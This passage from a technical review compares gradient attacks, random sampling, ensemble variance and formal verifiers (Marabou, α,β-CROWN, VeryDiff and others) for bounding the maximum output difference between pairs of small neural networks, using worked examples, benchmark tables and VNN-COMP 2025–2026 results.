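| Mountain Car, verifier | 8, 10, 15 | 2, 4, 15 | 2, 4, 15 |
| Mountain Car, samples | 1, 5, 8 | all except 4, 12, 14, 15 | 1, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13 |
| Aurora short, verifier | 7, 9, 16 | 7, 16 | 7, 16 |
| Aurora short, samples | 7, 15, 16 | 7, 9, 11, 16 | 7, 16 |
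| Aurora long, verifier | 20, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 | 20, 27, 28 |
| Aurora long, samples | 20, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 |
| Arithmetic, verifier | 5, 8, 10 | 1, 5, 8, 10 | 1, 5, 8, 10 |
| Arithmetic, samples | 6, 8, 10 | 1, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 5, 6, 8, 10 |

Amir and colleagues report that sampling kept bad networks in some cases on Mountain Car and short-training Aurora, and they take this as a further reason to use verification. But sampling kept only good networks on the other three benchmarks. On arithmetic, the five good networks were those they list with random seeds 1, 5, 6, 8 and 10. With MAX, sampling kept exactly those five, whereas using the verifier's distances removed network 6.

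The lists also narrow down where sampling failed. On Mountain Car, MAX removed only four networks, and two of them, 4 and 15, were good, so at least two of the four bad networks must have survived. Sampling had trouble there partly because many of the distances came from partial results. On short-training Aurora, COMBINED kept only networks 7 and 16, both good. At least one of networks 11 and 15 must be bad, so at least one of MAX and PERCENTILE failed.

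The most surprising results are for Cartpole, where PERCENTILE and COMBINED kept the same networks with 1,000 random inputs as with the verifier, while constrained PGD led to a bad network under every rule. On the four benchmarks where Amir and colleagues tested both random sampling and gradient attacks, sampling succeeded in at least 7 of 12 selections. The attacks succeeded in 5, if we count PGD's results rather than FGSM's for short-training Aurora.

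One possible reason is that sampling's errors are more even than an attack's. Every pair gets the same inputs, so sampling may underestimate most distances by a similar proportion, which preserves the order of the scores. An attack's error depends on which local maximum it reaches for each pair, so it may find the full distance for one pair and almost none for another.

The sampling results come from a single draw of 1,000 inputs, and another draw might lead to different networks being kept. Even so, they suggest that the Cartpole failures are more likely due to constrained PGD or the early stop than to a general weakness of low-compute methods.

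### The ensemble with the lowest variance

The last substitute replaced PDTs with the variance among the outputs of an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. This variance is a common sign of uncertainty. Amir and colleagues formed all 560 possible ensembles of three Cartpole networks and ran them on 10,000 random inputs. The ensemble with the lowest variance included network 8, a bad network.

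This was a demanding test because only 10 of the 560 ensembles consist entirely of good networks. It also changed what was scored, as well as the search method. A disagreement score compares a network with every other network in the pool, so a bad network cannot get a low score by agreeing with just two others. An ensemble of three can win on that kind of agreement, and with 560 candidates there are many chances for it to occur.

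A shortage of samples probably doesn't explain the failure. When Amir and colleagues scored each network against the whole pool, PERCENTILE found networks 6, 7 and 9 with a tenth as many inputs.

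## Whether stronger gradient attacks close the gap

Amir and colleagues tested only three gradient attacks, and the published versions lack several improvements that would take little extra compute. A better attack might have matched the verifier on more pairs, though they call their results "compelling evidence" that verification is superior to gradient attacks.

### How fair the comparison was

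As published, each attack runs once and returns the last input it reached instead of the best one it found. The papers omit the step sizes, but the code and benchmarks are public, so anyone can look up the settings and rerun the attacks.

The two methods also had very different amounts of computing time. The verifier had up to 12 hours for a single query. At a billion multiplications per second, one hour is enough for 600,000 PGD runs of 1,000 steps on an Aurora pair.

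How much those extra runs would help depends on the pair of networks. For the sum of ten copies of the example difference, about 2 random starts in 100,000 reach the maximum, and 600,000 runs would reach it about 14 times. With thirty copies, each start has a one in 80 trillion chance, so all 600,000 runs would almost certainly fail. Nobody knows which case the Aurora networks resemble more.

The results omit the size of each error and have no category for pairs on which an attack did better than the verifier. For example, if the verifier narrows the largest difference to between 24 and 25, an attack could improve on the verifier's lower bound by finding an input with a difference of 24.7.

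The networks favored the verifier because none had more than 80 ReLUs. On much larger networks, a verifier may time out on every query that matters, while the time for one gradient step grows only linearly with the number of weights. The study therefore can't show which method would find the larger difference on a large network in a fixed time.

A fairer test would give both methods the same computing time, use the attack improvements described earlier, and report the size of each error. Several studies of related problems come close to parts of this test.

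### Attacks compared with true maxima

Strong and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and a third attack, L-BFGS, on the ACAS Xu and TinyTaxiNet problems where the goal is to find the largest output or output difference. They then compared the results with the true maxima found by the exact programs.

L-BFGS tracks how the gradient changes between steps and uses this to choose the direction and length of later steps. This could help on a narrow ridge like the one in the earlier two-input example, where PGD kept stepping from side to side. The gradients on the two sides were (−2, 4) and (4, −2). Neither points along the ridge, but their average, (1, 1), points straight toward the corner with the maximum.

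L-BFGS came closest to the true maxima, but some attack results were still far below them. Strong and colleagues showed the gaps in a plot but did not report an average for each attack. They concluded that attacks may often be "close enough" when the user doesn't need a guarantee.

The stronger attacks usually took little extra time. The median run took 0.13 seconds for FGSM, 0.19 for PGD and 0.35 for L-BFGS. Several L-BFGS runs took much longer, up to 5,893 seconds, which Strong and colleagues blamed on a problem with their implementation.

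Guy Katz co-authored both this study and the later comparison on Aurora, Mountain Car and Cartpole, but the later one did not include L-BFGS. L-BFGS might have matched the verifier on some of the pairs that PGD underestimated. On the one-input example pair, it would probably do no better than PGD from x = 0, because the slope there leads to the lower peak. A better gradient method can get closer to the top of that peak, but it still needs a different starting point to find a higher one.

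### Why PGD misses inputs near the limit

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD fails to find an input that the network mislabels when one exists. They used four networks that recognise handwritten digits, all with the same architecture but each trained to resist pixel changes up to a different limit. For each of the 10,000 test images, the exact method either found a change within the limit that produced a wrong label or proved that none existed.

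The table below leaves out images that a network mislabelled before they were altered, since no attack is needed to cause those errors. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Limit per pixel | Images PGD could make wrong | Images the exact method could make wrong | Share PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 222 | 249 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 531 | 645 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,130 | 1,439 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 1,309 | 2,285 | 43% |

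To see which images PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the images by the smallest change that produced a wrong label. With one random start per image, PGD nearly always succeeded when this change was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the change approached the maximum allowed.

Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of some harmful input. If a tiny change is enough to fool the network, harmful inputs probably fill much of the allowed region, so many starting points lead to one. If fooling the network takes nearly the largest change allowed, harmful inputs lie only near the edge of the region, and their basins are likely to be small.

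When an attack looks for a difference of at least α between two networks, fewer peaks are high enough as α approaches the true maximum. On the example pair, small-step PGD finds a difference of 3.9 from almost any start, because both peaks are high enough, but it finds a difference of 5 from only 34% of starts. An attack may therefore easily find a fairly large difference and still have little chance of finding the largest.

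More restarts would have raised PGD's success rate in this experiment, but the results don't show by how much. The networks may also have been unusually hard to attack, because their training removed many of the easily found harmful inputs and left a larger share of difficult ones. The controllers in the PDT study were not trained to disagree less with one another, so their largest differences may be easier to find.

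### Fooling two networks at once

*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used networks without this special training. It searched for images that two networks both label wrongly. This joint error is different from divergence, because two networks that both label an 8 as a 3 agree with each other. The study is still relevant because, like the PDT comparison, it ran gradient attacks and a verifier on pairs of networks with a shared input.

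The researchers trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to recognise items of clothing. Each network had 30 ReLUs. For each dataset, they chose 200 images that all ten networks labelled correctly. They searched around each image with six different limits on how much each pixel could change, from 0.01 to 0.06. With 45 pairs of networks per dataset, this made 108,000 searches.

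An ordinary attack on the average of two networks could succeed by fooling one of them by a wide margin and leaving the other correct. The researchers avoided this by designing a new objective. For each network, they took the margin m, the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. The attack then lowered the sum of ELU(m) over both networks, where

ELU(m) = m if m ≥ 0, and e^m − 1 if m < 0.

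Lowering a margin from 2 to 1 reduces this sum by 1, but lowering it from −3 to −4 reduces it by only about 0.03. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever network still gives the correct label.

The table shows how many of the 108,000 searches found a joint error. In the first two attacks, the wrong label was the one with the second-highest score on the original image.

| Search method | Digits | Clothing | Total |
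|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step, fixed wrong label | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| FGSM, many steps, fixed wrong label | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| FGSM, many steps, any wrong label | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Verification | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

On digits, the strongest attack found about four times as many joint errors as the weakest, but only a third as many as the verifier. Across both datasets, it found 55% as many as the verifier, so it missed at least 22,275 joint errors that the verifier found.

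The verifier's count may be too low. To save time, its queries tested only the label with the second-highest score on the original image, while the strongest attack could use any wrong label. About 1% of the verifier's queries on pairs of digit networks also timed out.

The attacks also weren't much faster than verification here. An attack typically took a few seconds, as did a verification query on a pair of digit networks. But all three attacks were versions of FGSM, so an attack with many random restarts might have found considerably more.

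As with the PDT, the attacks' errors did not necessarily change which network ranked worst. The researchers divided each set of ten networks into two ensembles of five and gave each network a uniqueness score, which falls as it makes more joint errors with the other members. For the two digit ensembles, the average scores were 55% and 77% with the verifier and 83.1% and 92.5% with the strongest attack. The attack's scores were much too high, but they ranked the two ensembles correctly.

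When the published scores are averaged over the six limits, the strongest attack and the verifier rank the same network lowest in three of the four ensembles. In the fourth, the verifier's two lowest scores are less than 0.05 percentage points apart, and the attack ranks one of those two networks lowest. An attack that misses nearly half of the joint errors can thus be good enough to find the weakest member, even though it gives a poor estimate of how often that member fails.

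### Planted inputs that attacks miss

Tjeng and colleagues noted that their results suggest a way to make a network appear safe from PGD when it isn't, by training it so that its harmful inputs lie close to the limit. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks of roughly this kind to test verifiers, but these networks are also a severe test of attacks.

They trained 26 networks on made-up data with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and planted ten harmful inputs in each network. Every coordinate of a planted input was within 2% of its limit, which put the input near a corner of the allowed region. Training then had two goals:

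- The network had to give a wrong label at each planted input, but only by a narrow margin of about 0.01.
- It had to give the correct label at the other inputs that PGD found. For each example, training used PGD's results from the 300 most recent rounds, so that the network did not fix one weakness by bringing back another.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. For 206 of the 260 planted inputs, neither attack found a harmful input anywhere in the allowed region. Four of the networks had only ten input dimensions, like the arithmetic networks in the PDT study, and both attacks failed for 31 of their 40 planted inputs. These four networks were much larger than the arithmetic ones, though, with more than 3,000 ReLUs each.

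A harmful input can therefore exist even if 5 million gradient steps fail to find one, so no practical number of failed restarts can prove that there is none. In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted inputs to the nearest input with the correct label. It averaged 0.00026 in a region with a limit of 0.5, and 0.00073 in one with a limit of 0.2. The pockets of wrong labels around these inputs were so thin that an attack could easily step over them.

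The experiment doesn't show how common such pockets are in ordinary networks, and hiding them took a lot of effort. When Zhou and colleagues retrained four of the networks without the narrow margin, at most 1.2 of the ten planted inputs stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 when the margin was used. When training used PGD's results from only the latest round or the latest ten rounds, none stayed hidden. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide inputs from attacks, so it seems much less likely to hide one this well.

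The results also show only whether an attack produced a wrong label. When PGD missed a wrong label, it might have stopped just short of one or far from it. To judge what such a miss would mean for a PDT, we would need to know how close PGD came to the true maximum of its objective.

### Errors in the verifiers

The planted inputs also revealed mistakes by verifiers. A verifier must be wrong if it reports no harmful input in a region where Zhou and colleagues planted one. Of the four verifiers they tested, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou made this mistake.

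The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software package that both use to compute bounds. The package mishandled some average-pooling layers, which replace groups of neighbouring values with their averages. Its developers have fixed the bug.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly cleared all ten planted cases in one network that used a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs, and 19 of 20 across two vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but had not found the exact cause.

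No verifier made a false claim about the simpler ReLU networks, which most resemble those in the PDT study. This gives some support to the PDTs that Amir and colleagues computed with Marabou, but the test can miss serious errors. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard some branches at random. On four networks, neither program made a false claim until it discarded at least 38% of new branches.

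Most verifiers also failed to find most of the planted inputs within the 100-second limit. In the four networks with two convolutional layers, for example, no verifier found any of the 34 inputs that the attacks had missed. A complete verifier would eventually settle these cases if its code were correct, but within a practical time limit it may do no better than an attack.

A gradient attack can check a verifier's result. If the verifier's proof says the difference never exceeds 10 and an attack finds an input where it is 11, the proof is wrong. An attack that finds no such input only weakly supports the proof, because it could have missed one.

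### Searching over on/off patterns

Another way to strengthen an attack is to search over the on/off patterns of the ReLUs instead of relying on small steps through the input space. BaB-Attack does this and can find inputs that gradient attacks miss. It is named after branch and bound, a search in which a verifier splits ReLUs and discards branches.

The example pair shows why this can work. At x = 0, the ReLU b = ReLU(−x − 1) is inactive, and PGD climbs to the lower peak at x = 2. Suppose a search switches b to active and leaves the other two ReLUs as they are. This pattern covers the inputs from −4 to −1, where

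N2(x) − N1(x) = −4x − 5.

A linear program finds the maximum of this expression at x = −4, where the difference is 11. The search never has to cross the valley at x = −1.25, because changing the pattern takes it directly to another linear piece.

Choosing which patterns to try is difficult because there are usually far too many to test. An attack can pick the patterns that look most promising and ignore the rest. This makes it faster than a complete verifier, but its result is still only a lower bound.

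### Giving the verifier a head start

According to Zhou and colleagues, verifiers often run a quick attack before starting the more computationally intensive search. If the attack finds an input that meets the conditions, the answer is SAT and the search is unnecessary.

An attack can help even more with a PDT, because its result also helps in choosing which distance to test next. In the earlier example, bisection from 0 to 16 took five queries to reach a precision of 0.5. Suppose an attack first finds x = −4, where the difference is 11. Bisection from 11 to 16 would still take four queries, because the first few halvings narrow a wide interval quickly anyway. Testing a distance just above the attack's result works better. A single query at α = 11.5 returns UNSAT and leaves the interval from 11 to 11.5.

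The method also works if the attack finds only the lower peak of 4 at x = 2. The user then queries the verifier at α = 4.5, and it returns SAT with an input from x = −4 to x = −2.375, the only range where the difference reaches 4.5. This range is on the higher hill, so PGD can start from the returned input and climb to x = −4. A second query at α = 11.5 completes the search.

| Method | Queries on the example pair |
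|---|---|
| Bisection from 0 to 16 | 5 |
| Attack finds 4, then bisection from 4 to 16 | 5 |
| Attack finds 11, then bisection from 11 to 16 | 4 |
| Attack finds 4, then queries just above the best difference so far | 2 |
| Attack finds 11, then a query just above it | 1 |

In the earlier example, the user treated each failed attack as UNSAT, and bisection ended with the false interval from 4 to 4.5. Here, one query to a real verifier exposes the mistake and provides a better starting input. The user also doesn't need to choose an upper limit M, so can't set it too low.

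Testing just above the best result can take more queries than bisection. For the sum of ten copies of the example difference, PGD finds about 40 from the middle of the box, but the maximum is 110. Each SAT answer might move only one more coordinate to its higher hill, which adds 7. In the worst case, the search would need 11 queries (ten SAT and one UNSAT), while bisection from 0 to 160 would need nine. A sensible compromise is to test just above the attack's result first and switch to bisection if the verifier keeps finding larger differences.

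Reducing the number of queries doesn't reduce the time proportionally, because a good attack mostly removes the easier queries. The verifier still has to resolve the hard query just above the true maximum.

A program that searches for the maximum directly, such as MarabouOpt, can start with the attack's result as its best value so far. Suppose the program splits c on the example pair and examines the active branch first. The upper bound there is 7, which the real networks do not attain, so the program would normally have to examine that branch further. If the attack has already found a difference of 11, the program can discard the branch immediately.

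The Aurora results suggest that this combination could require far fewer queries. PGD matched the verifier on 104 of the 120 short-training pairs. For most of these, the verifier would only have needed to rule out one distance slightly above PGD's result. The other 16 pairs would have needed at least one SAT answer first. Even with two linear cases for each distance, a few hundred queries might have been enough for this batch, while the study reports 24,000 for Aurora. The 12 queries that timed out could still have been a problem, especially if they were closest to the true maximum.

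## Networks too large for exact verification

Amir and colleagues could verify their pairs because the networks were tiny. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 90,000 times as many as an Aurora network. Verifiers can now prove some properties of networks that large, but usually only over small regions of inputs, and rarely for two networks at once.

### What verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

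The best public measure of what verifiers can handle is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of queries with time limits, and the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

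In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%. Time limits averaged about 141 seconds per query, compared with up to 12 hours in the PDT study. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | about 90 s | 100% |
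| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average | 100% |

Smaller networks are not always easier to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of the 200 queries about them. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and the benchmark excludes queries that a quick method could settle. Image recognition accounted for 206 of the 209 regular queries that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

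Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. A false proof could easily go unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had also removed the queries on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

The width of the input region matters too. The transformer queries allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. The Cersyve queries are more like PDT queries, because they cover every state of a control system within wide limits. The Cersyve networks are also about as large as a pair from the PDT study, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries, so current verifiers may be able to compute the study's PDTs much faster than Marabou did. The competition results give much less reason to expect success on a large network with a wide input region.

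### Finding violations and proving there are none

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, can be used to compare the difficulty of attack and proof. It runs PGD first. If PGD finds nothing, SuperSimple computes bounds without splitting any ReLUs, and it answers "unknown" if the bounds are too loose.

This was enough to find 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN found. But SuperSimple completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. One sentence-classification benchmark supplied 662 of each tool's counterexamples. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple still found 66% as many counterexamples but completed only 24% as many proofs. For a large pair of networks, a good upper bound is probably much harder to get than a good lower bound.

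SobolBox went further and treated some failed searches as proofs. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and answers UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 UNSAT answers and marked two of its answers incorrect. α,β-CROWN solved every query on four of the five benchmarks where SobolBox earned these credits, confirming 195 of the 204 answers.

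That is a good record for a method without proofs, but 203 of the 204 answers came from benchmarks with at most five inputs, where a search can cover much of the region. The record is little evidence of how the method would perform on Aurora, which has 30 inputs, or on an image classifier with thousands.

### Queries about two networks

VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, used to allow only one network per query, so anyone comparing two networks had to merge them first, as Amir and colleagues did. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file differs from the files engineers deploy. Merging also prevents the verifier from sharing bounds between copies when a query uses the same network twice.

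Version 2.0 accepts several networks in one query. It also lets the user declare two networks isomorphic, meaning roughly that they have the same layout. A verifier could use this to match each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other.

All the regular benchmarks in 2026 were also available in the old format, so none of them needed this feature. The extended benchmark isomorphic_acasxu_2026 was available only in the new format. Its name and format suggest that it compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks, but Ladner and colleagues do not describe it, so we can't tell how wide the regions were or how similar the networks' weights were. With about 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, giving 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. The next three tools solved 40, 38 and 32.

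### Why subtracting separate bounds is too loose

Comparing a network with an exact copy of itself shows why matching the neurons helps. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, do this with a small network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The two copies always return the same number, so their PDT is zero. The first ReLU is always active, but the second is unstable because its input, s = x1 − x2, ranges from −1 to 1. A common relaxation bounds ReLU(s) between s/2 and s/2 + 1/2.

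With this band, each copy's output lies between 0 and 2.5. Subtracting one range from the other gives a difference between −2.5 and 2.5.

A better method expresses both copies' bounds in terms of the same x1 and x2, so most terms cancel. But each copy could still be anywhere in its own band, which leaves a difference between −0.5 and 0.5. Athavale and colleagues get −1 to 1 at this step because their example uses a band twice as wide as necessary.

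Differential verification bounds the difference itself. Both copies of the second ReLU receive the same input, so their outputs differ by zero.

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Subtract the two output ranges | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Subtract linear bounds that share the inputs | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Bound the difference directly | 0 to 0 |

The error grows with the number of unstable ReLUs. If the network added up 100 ReLUs like the second one, the middle method would give bounds of −50 to 50, even though the true difference would still be zero. A complete verifier could remove this error by splitting ReLUs, but that may take many splits.

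### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Differential verification pairs each neuron in N1 with the neuron in the same position in N2. If p and q are the lists of values in the same layer of N1 and N2, the method computes bounds on p, q and their difference d = p − q, layer by layer from the inputs to the outputs.

1. Both networks receive the same input, so d starts at zero.
2. At a weighted sum with weights W1 and W2 and constants b1 and b2, the new difference is

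   W1·d + (W1 − W2)·q + (b1 − b2).

The difference at each layer is the sum of the difference carried forward from earlier layers and the difference that the layer itself creates. A ReLU leaves the difference unchanged if both neurons are active and makes it zero if both are inactive. In every case, the new difference lies between zero and the old one, because a ReLU never enlarges or reverses a difference. At the output, the bound furthest from zero gives an upper bound on the PDT. If that bound is too loose, the method splits the input region and repeats the calculation on each part.

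Suppose we compress the network above by changing the −1 in its second ReLU to −0.9. The first pair of ReLUs still has a difference of zero. The inputs to the second pair are x1 − x2 and x1 − 0.9·x2, so their difference is −0.1·x2, which lies between −0.1 and 0. Neither the ReLU nor the output layer enlarges this difference, so the PDT is at most 0.1. This bound is exact, because the outputs differ by 0.1 at x1 = x2 = 1. Subtracting separate linear bounds would give a looser range, −0.53 to 0.5.

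A second example shows what splitting does, using N1(x) = ReLU(x) and N2(x) = ReLU(1.5x) on the box from −1 to 0.2. Before the ReLUs, the difference is −0.5x, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so the first upper bound is 0.5. But that value comes from x = −1, where both networks return zero.

| Parts of the box | Upper bound on each part | Overall upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
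| −1 to −0.4; −0.4 to 0.2 | 0; 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 to −0.4; −0.4 to −0.1; −0.1 to 0.2 | 0; 0; 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two splits are enough to reach the true maximum of 0.1. With more inputs, the method also has to choose which one to split. Halving the range of each of the 30 Aurora inputs once would create over a billion boxes.

### From ReluDiff to differential zonotopes

ReluDiff introduced this approach in 2020 and reported speedups of orders of magnitude over tools that did not track the difference. Its successor, NeuroDiff (2020), uses tighter bounds at each ReLU and keeps more of them as formulas in the inputs instead of reducing them to numbers. NeuroDiff reported being up to 1,000 times faster and five times more accurate than the best earlier tool.

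Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which tracks three zonotopes, one for each network and one for their difference. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. The unknowns represent the inputs and the errors from relaxing ReLUs. An unknown that appears in two values can cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

The researchers tested VeryDiff on ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers, comparing each network with a pruned copy. The largest classifier had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs, far more than any network in the PDT study. Each tool had two minutes per query to prove that the difference between the two networks' outputs stayed below a given limit or find an input where it did not.

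| Networks | Compared with | Proofs: VeryDiff / other tool | Counterexamples: VeryDiff / other tool | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 150 / 110 | 153 / 109 | 141 |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 / 121 | 153 / 150 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 / 121 | 161 / 79 | 43 |
| Digits | Marabou | 352 / 10 | 62 / 24 | 184 |
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 / 175 | 62 / 110 | 517 |
| Digits | NeuroDiff | 457 / 410 | 242 / 48 | 4.5 |

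The NeuroDiff rows have different totals because that tool checks only one of the networks' outputs. The speedups cover only queries that both tools solved.

The comparison put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it had to run on a single processor thread without a GPU. Teuber and colleagues also warn that the 517-fold speedup may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings for digit classifiers reserved most of its time for tightening bounds. A cleaner test compared VeryDiff with and without its differential bounds, leaving everything else unchanged. VeryDiff completed about 15 times as many proofs for the digit classifiers with the bounds as without them.

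On digits, α,β-CROWN still found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, probably because it uses stronger attacks. Differential bounds tighten the upper bound, but they are not designed to find the input where the networks differ most.

A 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues applies differential zonotopes to a single network that receives two slightly different inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, tests whether a confident classification can change when each input moves by at most a set amount. The previous method was tested only on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled an activity classifier with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs over its full normalised input range, completing one proof in 1.4 seconds. A similar proof for an ACAS Xu network took 6,742 seconds.

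These results show that differential bounds can work over wide regions, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Both runs use the same network, so W1 − W2 is zero in every layer and only the change in the input creates a difference.

### From output differences to changed labels

Engineers who compress a classifier often care more about whether its label changes than about how much its scores change. A small PDT does not guarantee that the label stays the same. If the original network's top two scores are only 0.05 apart, a change of 0.03 in each could swap them.

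Teuber and colleagues found that differential bounds actually slowed VeryDiff down when it had to prove that two classifiers always chose the same label. The bounds helped when the proof covered only inputs on which the original was confident. If a classifier gives its chosen label a probability of at least δ, that label's score must lead every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the lead is about 2.2. If each of the compressed network's scores differs from the original's by less than 1.1, the compressed network must choose the same label, because two changes that small cannot close the gap. VeryDiff checks for label agreement more precisely with a linear program. On networks that classify particle jets, it completed 77 proofs of this kind, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

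### Networks trained from different seeds

The networks in the PDT study started from different random weights, so differential verification may help much less.

One reason is that W1 − W2 is large in every layer. In the weighted-sum formula, this difference multiplies all the values in the layer, and the resulting bounds pass through the next layer's weights. Teuber and colleagues note that larger weight differences may reduce VeryDiff's advantage. They tested pruned networks, some of which were trained further, but not networks trained independently.

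The pairing can also be wrong. Swapping the two ReLUs in the small network above leaves its output unchanged:

N1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

N2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

Pairing the neurons by position now compares x1 + x2 with x1 − x2. Their difference is 2·x2, which lies between 0 and 2, and the second pair's difference is −2·x2. A method that keeps only a numerical range for each pair gets −2 to 2 at the output, which is looser than the −0.5 to 0.5 from subtracting separate linear bounds. VeryDiff's rules give a tighter range than that method because they keep track of the inputs, but their range of −0.5 to 0.5 only matches the one from separate bounds.

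Reordering N2's neurons before pairing them would bring the bounds back to zero. For trained networks, a program could look for the ordering that makes the weights most similar. But if the networks were trained from different seeds, there may be no ordering that matches them closely, because they can compute similar outputs in different ways. In that case, running a general verifier on the merged pair is safer, and differential bounds are worth testing as an addition.

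### Gradient attacks on large models

A gradient attack uses only the two networks' outputs and their gradients with respect to the input, so it remains practical for networks far too large to verify exactly. It doesn't require the networks to have similar weights.

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) tested an attack called DIVA on image classifiers and their compressed versions. DIVA uses gradient ascent to look for images that the compressed model mislabels and the original labels correctly. Compared with PGD, DIVA was only 1.7% to 3.6% worse at fooling the compressed model, but 1.9 to 4.2 times more likely to leave the original's answer unchanged.

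PGD did worse on the second measure because its images often fooled both models. Attacking one model is therefore a poor way to look for disagreement between two. The objective has to include both models, as it does in the PDT study.

DIVA's success rates count images on which the labels differ. They don't measure how close the attack came to the largest possible difference in the outputs, and no exact result exists for comparison. Language models add another difficulty because their input is text. A gradient step can change the numbers that represent a word, but the new numbers usually don't correspond to any other word.

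### The interval between attack and proof

For large networks, the practical answer is often an interval. An attack finds an input where the outputs differ by L, and a verifier proves that the difference never exceeds U, so

L ≤ PDT ≤ U.

Even if the verifier stops early, the largest upper bound among the parts of the region it has not ruled out is a valid U. Like MarabouOpt, the verifier can discard any part whose upper bound is no higher than L.

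In the splitting example above, an attack finds a difference of 0.1 at x = 0.2. The interval from L to U is 0.1 to 0.5 at first, and 0.1 to 0.2 after one split. After the second split, L and U are both 0.1, so the PDT must be 0.1.

When L and U differ, L may be too low, U may be too high, or both. In the earlier pair with a PDT of 11, an attack from x = 0 finds 4 and the first relaxation gives 15, so both bounds are loose. The bounds alone give no reason to think 11 is more likely than any other value between them, and their midpoint is not an estimate of the PDT. A better attack could raise L, and more splitting could lower U.

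Many decisions do not require the exact PDT. For example, an engineer might accept a compressed network only if its output never differs from the original's by more than a tolerance T.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| U ≤ T | The compressed network is acceptable |
| L > T | The compressed network is not acceptable |
| L ≤ T < U | Neither has been established |

If the interval is 4 to 15, a tolerance of 20 or 3 gives a clear answer, but a tolerance of 10 does not.

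Intervals can also be enough to decide which network to remove from a pool. In the earlier example with four networks, suppose the attack and verifier show that the good networks A, B and C differ from each other by 1 to 3 and from D by 7 to 12. D's disagreement score is then between 7 and 12, while each good network's score is between (1 + 1 + 7)/3 = 3 and (3 + 3 + 12)/3 = 6. D must therefore have the highest score, even though none of the six distances is known precisely.

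For networks with output constraints, an upper bound on the plain difference is also an upper bound on each c-distance that exists, because the constraints only remove inputs.

L should never be greater than U. Rounding can explain a tiny conflict, since verifiers often model exact arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision. The 2026 competition allowed for this by giving full points for a counterexample that missed an output condition by no more than 0.0001, though such a counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. A larger conflict points to a mistake, most likely in the proof. Such mistakes still happen. The organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one from α,β-CROWN.

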